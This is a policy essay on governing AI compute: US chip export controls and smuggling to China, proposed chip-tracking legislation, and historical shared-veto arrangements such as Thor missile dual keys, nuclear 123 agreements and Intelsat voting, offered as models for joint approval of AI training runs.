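Servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which are banned from export to China, are openly on sale there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The markup suggests that the controls make these chips scarce in China without keeping them out.

It also suggests that fines alone are a weak deterrent. A smuggler who buys a server for $600,000 and sells it for $3.4 million makes $2.8 million before expenses. A civil fine of twice the sale price would be $6.8 million, so the smuggler would still expect to gain unless the chance of paying it was above 41 per cent. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom US prosecutors can arrest. Some suspects are in the United States. The three men charged over the alleged replica-server scheme,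 for instance, were affiliated with Super Micro, an American company.

For the 2026 budget year, Congress set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce its restrictions on who uses advanced chips and how, according to Mondaq. That is about 50 cents for each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. At the higher end of published estimates, a network of servers for location checks could cost the whole amount. BIS can also use its general budget, but it depends on sellers to do most of the checking.

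Alvarez & Marsal argue that smuggling shows the controls matter, because nobody would spend so much to evade a rule that had no effect. This is partly right, because smuggling does show that Chinese buyers want the chips and can't easily get them legally. But it doesn't show how much the controls slow down Chinese AI.

In ChinaTalk's model of the November rule, each additional 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of China's most advanced compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the title of ChinaTalk's article would therefore require the government to stop roughly half of the renting. The model covers compute rather than what Chinese AI systems can do, and Chinese developers may be able to catch up in other ways, such as by copying American models.

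### What the industry objects to

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. This answers the objection about lost revenue for Nvidia as long as those customers are waiting, but it does little for a data centre in Johor that borrowed money to serve Chinese customers.

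A more lasting concern is that foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei extended its cloud AI service to nine more countries in April 2026, including four of the five that now need licences for American chips. Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in China, and BIS defended the January rule partly by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. But China's restrictions on the H200 weaken the argument for selling there, since its government is promoting domestic chips whether or not American ones are available. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, rejects such sales altogether, saying the best chips are "simply not for sale" to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

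Lawyers object most strongly to BIS's claim that its 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. BIS now encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims "contestable", and National Law Review describes them as a retroactive ban. The objection has force because companies built whole data centres on the understanding that the rule did not cover them, apparently without BIS stopping them. Punishing them now would also teach recipients that a provider may reinterpret its conditions after they have invested. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that, a few days before the new rule, Nvidia told its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese, which is close to the limit BIS says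 has existed since 2023.

BIS also promises to judge licence applications case by case without saying what it will consider. It is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer within the 90 days. This is a serious problem for an honest operator, especially since licence decisions have become much slower. Companies can ask BIS for clearer criteria in comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

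### What Congress may add

Congress is close to turning parts of this system into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Provisions added by the White House would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If the act passed, an administration could not reopen the blocked sales just by changing its own rule, as happened with the H200.

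The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it told cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its tracking software.

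Leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach the two bills to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure removed from last year's bill, but this time the bills have remained in the package after the stage at which administrations usually press for final changes.

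The effect of the Chip Security Act will depend on what the Commerce Department accepts as a mechanism. Smugglers can choose not to install monitoring software like Nvidia's. If the check were in the chip's firmware, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security could treat a chip that stopped responding as a reason for a site visit.

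## What shared vetoes have done in practice

BIS alone decides whether to license chip exports. Sastry and colleagues expect that requiring several parties to approve instead would restrain reckless members but might also block good work. Governments have shared control of nuclear missiles, nuclear fuel and satellites for decades, and their experience provides some evidence for both predictions.

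### Two keys for one missile

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted up to 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. Under an agreement signed in February 1958, after 18 months of negotiation, a launch required a joint decision by the two governments. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that the British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could physically prevent a launch.

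Neither government ever proposed a launch, so the keys never had to block one, and nobody can tell whether they would have restrained a reckless government. The history is more informative about how a veto weakens when its holders need to act quickly.

The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the Americans much firmer control than a key. But readying the missiles would have taken 57 hours with warheads from a central store, or 24 hours with warheads from stores at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the warheads were fitted permanently, although the US Secretary of State was advised that one firing key would then be America's only real control. Approvers of AI training runs would face similar pressure if a rival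 developer were close behind. They might sign licences months in advance, which would keep the formal veto but remove most of its force.

In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the fault on every Thor. The American veto was also weaker than the British one, because only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, but perhaps possible that a British crew could have armed a missile on its own. A government that hosted a shared data centre and employed its staff would have a similar advantage over its partners.

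Launching the Thor missiles required a joint British and American decision, but preparing them for launch did not. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's bomber force had 59 of the 60 missiles brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the US authorities. At the time, American officials were treating the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow meant to fire them. Britain also had no veto over an American attack on Cuba, which could have started a war in which the Thors would be used. Its military chiefs learned that any notice of an attack might be "information rather than consultation".

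The US and British governments also agreed in June 1958 on how they would consult before using any US nuclear forces based in Britain. According to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of that agreement, later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed it. A duty to consult is more flexible than a second key, but the party with the weapons can ignore it.

The Thor agreement was due to expire in November 1964 because Britain had objected to a draft with no end date. In July 1962 the British government decided that the missiles cost too much and could not survive a first strike. It told the Americans the next month, and the last missiles went off duty in August 1963.

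### Locks that serve one commander

Sastry and colleagues compare joint approval of training runs with permissive action links, the coded locks on US nuclear weapons. The comparison is misleading because the locks were designed to enforce one government's authority.

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. A memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists the possible aims: stopping a deranged individual, satisfying the legal requirement of US control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available equipment could not fully achieve the last aim. He expected the programme to cost about $23 million and take until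 August 1964.

A locked weapon worked only after someone entered a code. American commanders could keep the code at whatever level they chose, or release it in an emergency to the American custodian on the spot. An allied crew might have the missile, but it had no share of the code and could not stop the Americans from using it. Some later locks let two people each hold half of a code, which protects against one disloyal officer but doesn't give a second government a say in whether the weapon is used.

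A permissive action link therefore resembles an offline licence from a single regulator, though it may still restrain reckless users. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still lacked these locks at the time of the Cuban crisis, and Twigge and Scott report that Kennedy and his officials were very worried that someone might fire the missiles without permission. The Thors, which never had the locks, are a better precedent for joint approval.

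### Asking permission to process nuclear fuel

The United States has a much longer record of giving and withholding consent in civil nuclear power. Its main concerns are enrichment, which turns uranium into reactor fuel but can also produce bomb material, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

A country that wants American reactors or fuel has to sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States has concluded more than 20 of them (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). The country must get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material it receives, or any material it produces in American-supplied facilities. It also needs approval to transfer either to anyone else. Each agreement has only one veto holder, so it is closer to a provider's usage condition than to joint approval, but it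 shows what happens when a recipient needs repeated approval.

#### Fifty years of asking

South Korea needs written US consent to enrich uranium, and may enrich it only to below 20 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026). It also needs approval to reprocess used fuel. The country runs 26 reactors and, counting its export projects, needs fuel for about 40. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception* reports that Washington has withheld permission for enrichment and reprocessing for half a century.

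A supplier may be slow to give up its veto even when it needs the recipient's help. South Korea now wants standing US approval for low-level enrichment and reprocessing, so that it doesn't have to ask case by case. Japan already has advance consent to reprocess. In October 2025 the United States agreed to support a process that would lead to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing. A year later, a US official said the two sides still had "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. That same day, a US official in Seoul described Korean companies as almost mandatory partners in America's nuclear expansion (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

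This is good evidence that a veto can hold up work for decades. How much the delay hurt South Korea is harder to judge, because the country built one of the world's largest nuclear industries anyway and bought its enriched fuel from abroad. People also disagree about whether the veto blocked good work. A South Korean planner sees fifty years of obstruction, but an American official worried about the spread of bomb-making technology could call the veto a success.

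#### A deadlock that ended in concessions

Nuclear talks with Saudi Arabia stalled for more than a decade. The United States wanted the Saudis to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The Trump administration dropped both demands from the agreement signed in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which criticises the deal. The Saudis had other possible suppliers and had sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. As with development aid, competition made it hard for a supplier to insist on its conditions.

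Under the agreement, the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense. If they approve it, an American company will build and run the plant. If they don't, Saudi Arabia may not pursue enrichment alone or with another partner for ten years.

A day after the signing, Trump said the deal would depend on whether Saudi Arabia recognised Israel, according to *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (The Korea Times, 2026). Approvers of training runs could bargain in the same way unless the rules limited the grounds for refusal.

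#### After a breach

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and heavy water peacefully, and it called the explosion peaceful. By then neither supplier could take back the plutonium.

In 1978 Congress passed a stricter law, which provides for halting exports to a country that tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement. American agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons must now also let the United States demand the return of what it supplied, and of any bomb-usable material made with it, if the country tests a device or abandons its safeguards agreement.

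A supplier's right to demand something back doesn't guarantee its return, but it is useful for that right to cover what the equipment produces as well as the equipment itself. A compute provider could reserve such a right over models trained on its chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on chips for China tries something similar. The right would be harder to enforce for models than for plutonium, because models are so easy to copy.

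An American refusal to export nuclear material isn't always final either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear exports and must apply the conditions set by law, but the president can overrule it if refusing would seriously harm US non-proliferation goals or security. The export goes ahead after 60 days unless Congress objects. President Carter used this power in 1980 to send India reactor fuel that the commission had refused to license. In 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the law's requirements, although India still had nuclear weapons. If several approvers belong to one government, its leader may be able to overrule them in the same way.

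### Voting on shared satellites

Intelsat is a closer model for partners who pay for compute together. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members shared the costs according to their expected use, and their votes matched their shares. The United States began with a 60.1 per cent share, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.

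The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the governing committee to try for unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could decide them alone. But on 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and launches, supporters needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had, which in practice meant the United States plus partners with at least 12.5 votes.

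If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some of these matters, including the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the system working. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, which left the European members with about 31.4. To block a decision at first, opponents needed more than

100 − 60.1 − 12.5 = 27.4 votes,

so the Europeans could do it together. After 60 days they needed more than

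100 − 60.1 − 8.5 = 31.4 votes,

so they also needed Canada, Australia or Japan. The Europeans could delay a launch for two months, but they could not stop it if the other three sided with the United States.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. Forethought reports that most of its decisions were unanimous. This record is evidence that vetoes don't inevitably paralyse a joint project. It is weaker evidence that the smaller members had much influence, because they may have agreed to things they knew they couldn't prevent for long. The members also wanted the same product, and a bad satellite would have cost them money rather than endangering anyone.

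The rules on money also prevented deadlock by letting a reluctant government protect its own budget without stopping the project. Members agreed to share an estimated $200 million in costs and had no obligation beyond that. If one declined to contribute more, the others could cover its part and take over a corresponding share of the votes. If the total was going to exceed $300 million, the members had to hold a special conference first.

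CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Its largest contributors have still delayed a project that needed their money. In June 1994, 17 of its 19 members voted to build the Large Hadron Collider, but Germany and Britain held out for larger payments from the host countries, France and Switzerland. CERN's council approved the collider that December, after the hosts offered more.

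#### Renegotiating the votes

The other Intelsat members accepted American dominance partly because the 1964 terms were temporary. They aimed to replace those terms by January 1970, but the new agreement didn't take effect until February 1973. The old terms stayed in force in the meantime, which kept the satellites running but gave the United States little reason to hurry. Forethought says American negotiators had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

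The replacement, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), limits any board member to 40 per cent of the votes. If the board can't agree unanimously, it can pass an important decision with the approval of either at least four members who hold two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members, however few votes they hold. The United States therefore needed at least three other board members to join it to block a decision.

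A refusal to spend joint money also didn't have to end a project. Intelsat could finance separate satellites for some members' own use only if every member agreed. Without that agreement, the members who wanted the satellites could still pay for them themselves. This works well for satellites, but it would defeat the purpose of a veto over a dangerous training run.

### Copying Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". It presents the plan as a work in progress, with many details likely to be wrong. The nine suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AI and would stop training leading models outside the project.

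Under Forethought's proposal for an international project, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Forethought argues that giving the other countries influence over only a few decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project without slowing it down too much.

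| Rule | What an important decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, first 60 days | The United States plus 12.5 votes | The United States, or the European members together |
| Intelsat 1964, some matters after 60 days | The United States plus 8.5 votes | The United States, or the European members with Canada, Australia or Japan |
| Intelsat 1971 | Four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members | Any four board members with more than a third of the votes |
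| Forethought's plan for AI | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | The United States, or any four founders |

The partners' power would also depend on who else had bought shares. The eight other founders would share 15 per cent of the equity, and the remaining 33 per cent would go to other countries and investors. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so if one founder dissented, the others would need votes from other shareholders. If only the founders had votes, the United States would have 78 per cent, and its partners' influence would depend entirely on the requirement that six founders agree.

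The plan's examples of major decisions are choosing the goals built into the AI, releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deploying finished systems. They don't include starting a training run, so the United States could apparently order one alone. Like Britain's veto over the Thors, the partners' veto would apply late in the process, which may be too late if the model becomes dangerous during training.

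The plan also includes physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also keep part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures would probably restrain the United States more than voting rules alone, but if any founder could use the kill switches by itself, one government could halt the project during a dispute.

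Belfield suggests a different partnership, in which the United States, its allies and AI companies start with a pilot project. They would gradually increase their investment based on the results and only later bring in the remaining projects. This would let the partners test their voting rules while a deadlock would still do little harm. However, outside developers would be free to race ahead during the pilot.

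### Writing the rules for a compute veto

A time limit like Intelsat's would suit routine requests for compute. If the approvers could not agree on next month's allocation within a fixed period, they could extend the current one with fewer votes. The same rule would be bad for the largest training runs, because a developer could get a dangerous proposal through by waiting. In the earlier example with five approvers, lowering the requirement from four votes to three raises the share of dangerous proposals that pass from 3 to 16 per cent.

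Congress uses different defaults for different nuclear agreements. An agreement that meets the nine conditions in the Atomic Energy Act can take effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days, unless Congress passes a law to stop it. If the president has exempted an agreement from any of the conditions, Congress must pass a law approving it. Approvers of compute could use a similar rule, letting requests within agreed limits go ahead if nobody objects in time and requiring enough signatures for anything beyond those limits.

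This works only if someone keeps the limits up to date. The Saudi agreement omits the Additional Protocol but still gets the easier treatment, because the protocol dates from 1997 and Congress never added it to the nine conditions. A limit on training compute would become outdated much faster as algorithms improve.

Advance consent would spare developers South Korea's problem of having to ask repeatedly. The approvers could authorise a class of work, such as experiments below a certain size on named models, for a year, and suspend the authorisation after a specified breach. They should also give any refusal an end date and explain their reasons, so that the developer knows what to change before applying again. Otherwise, one cautious approver could block a project forever without justifying the decision.

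The members also need to agree on what happens when one leaves. An Intelsat member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including an agreed sum for future costs under existing contracts. That is enough when the shared property is a satellite, but a member of an AI project could leave with a copy of the model. American nuclear agreements deal with a similar problem by requiring safeguards on supplied material to continue forever, even if cooperation ends. An AI consortium could require members to keep observing limits on the use of its models after they leave, but it could enforce those limits only if no member could run the models alone.
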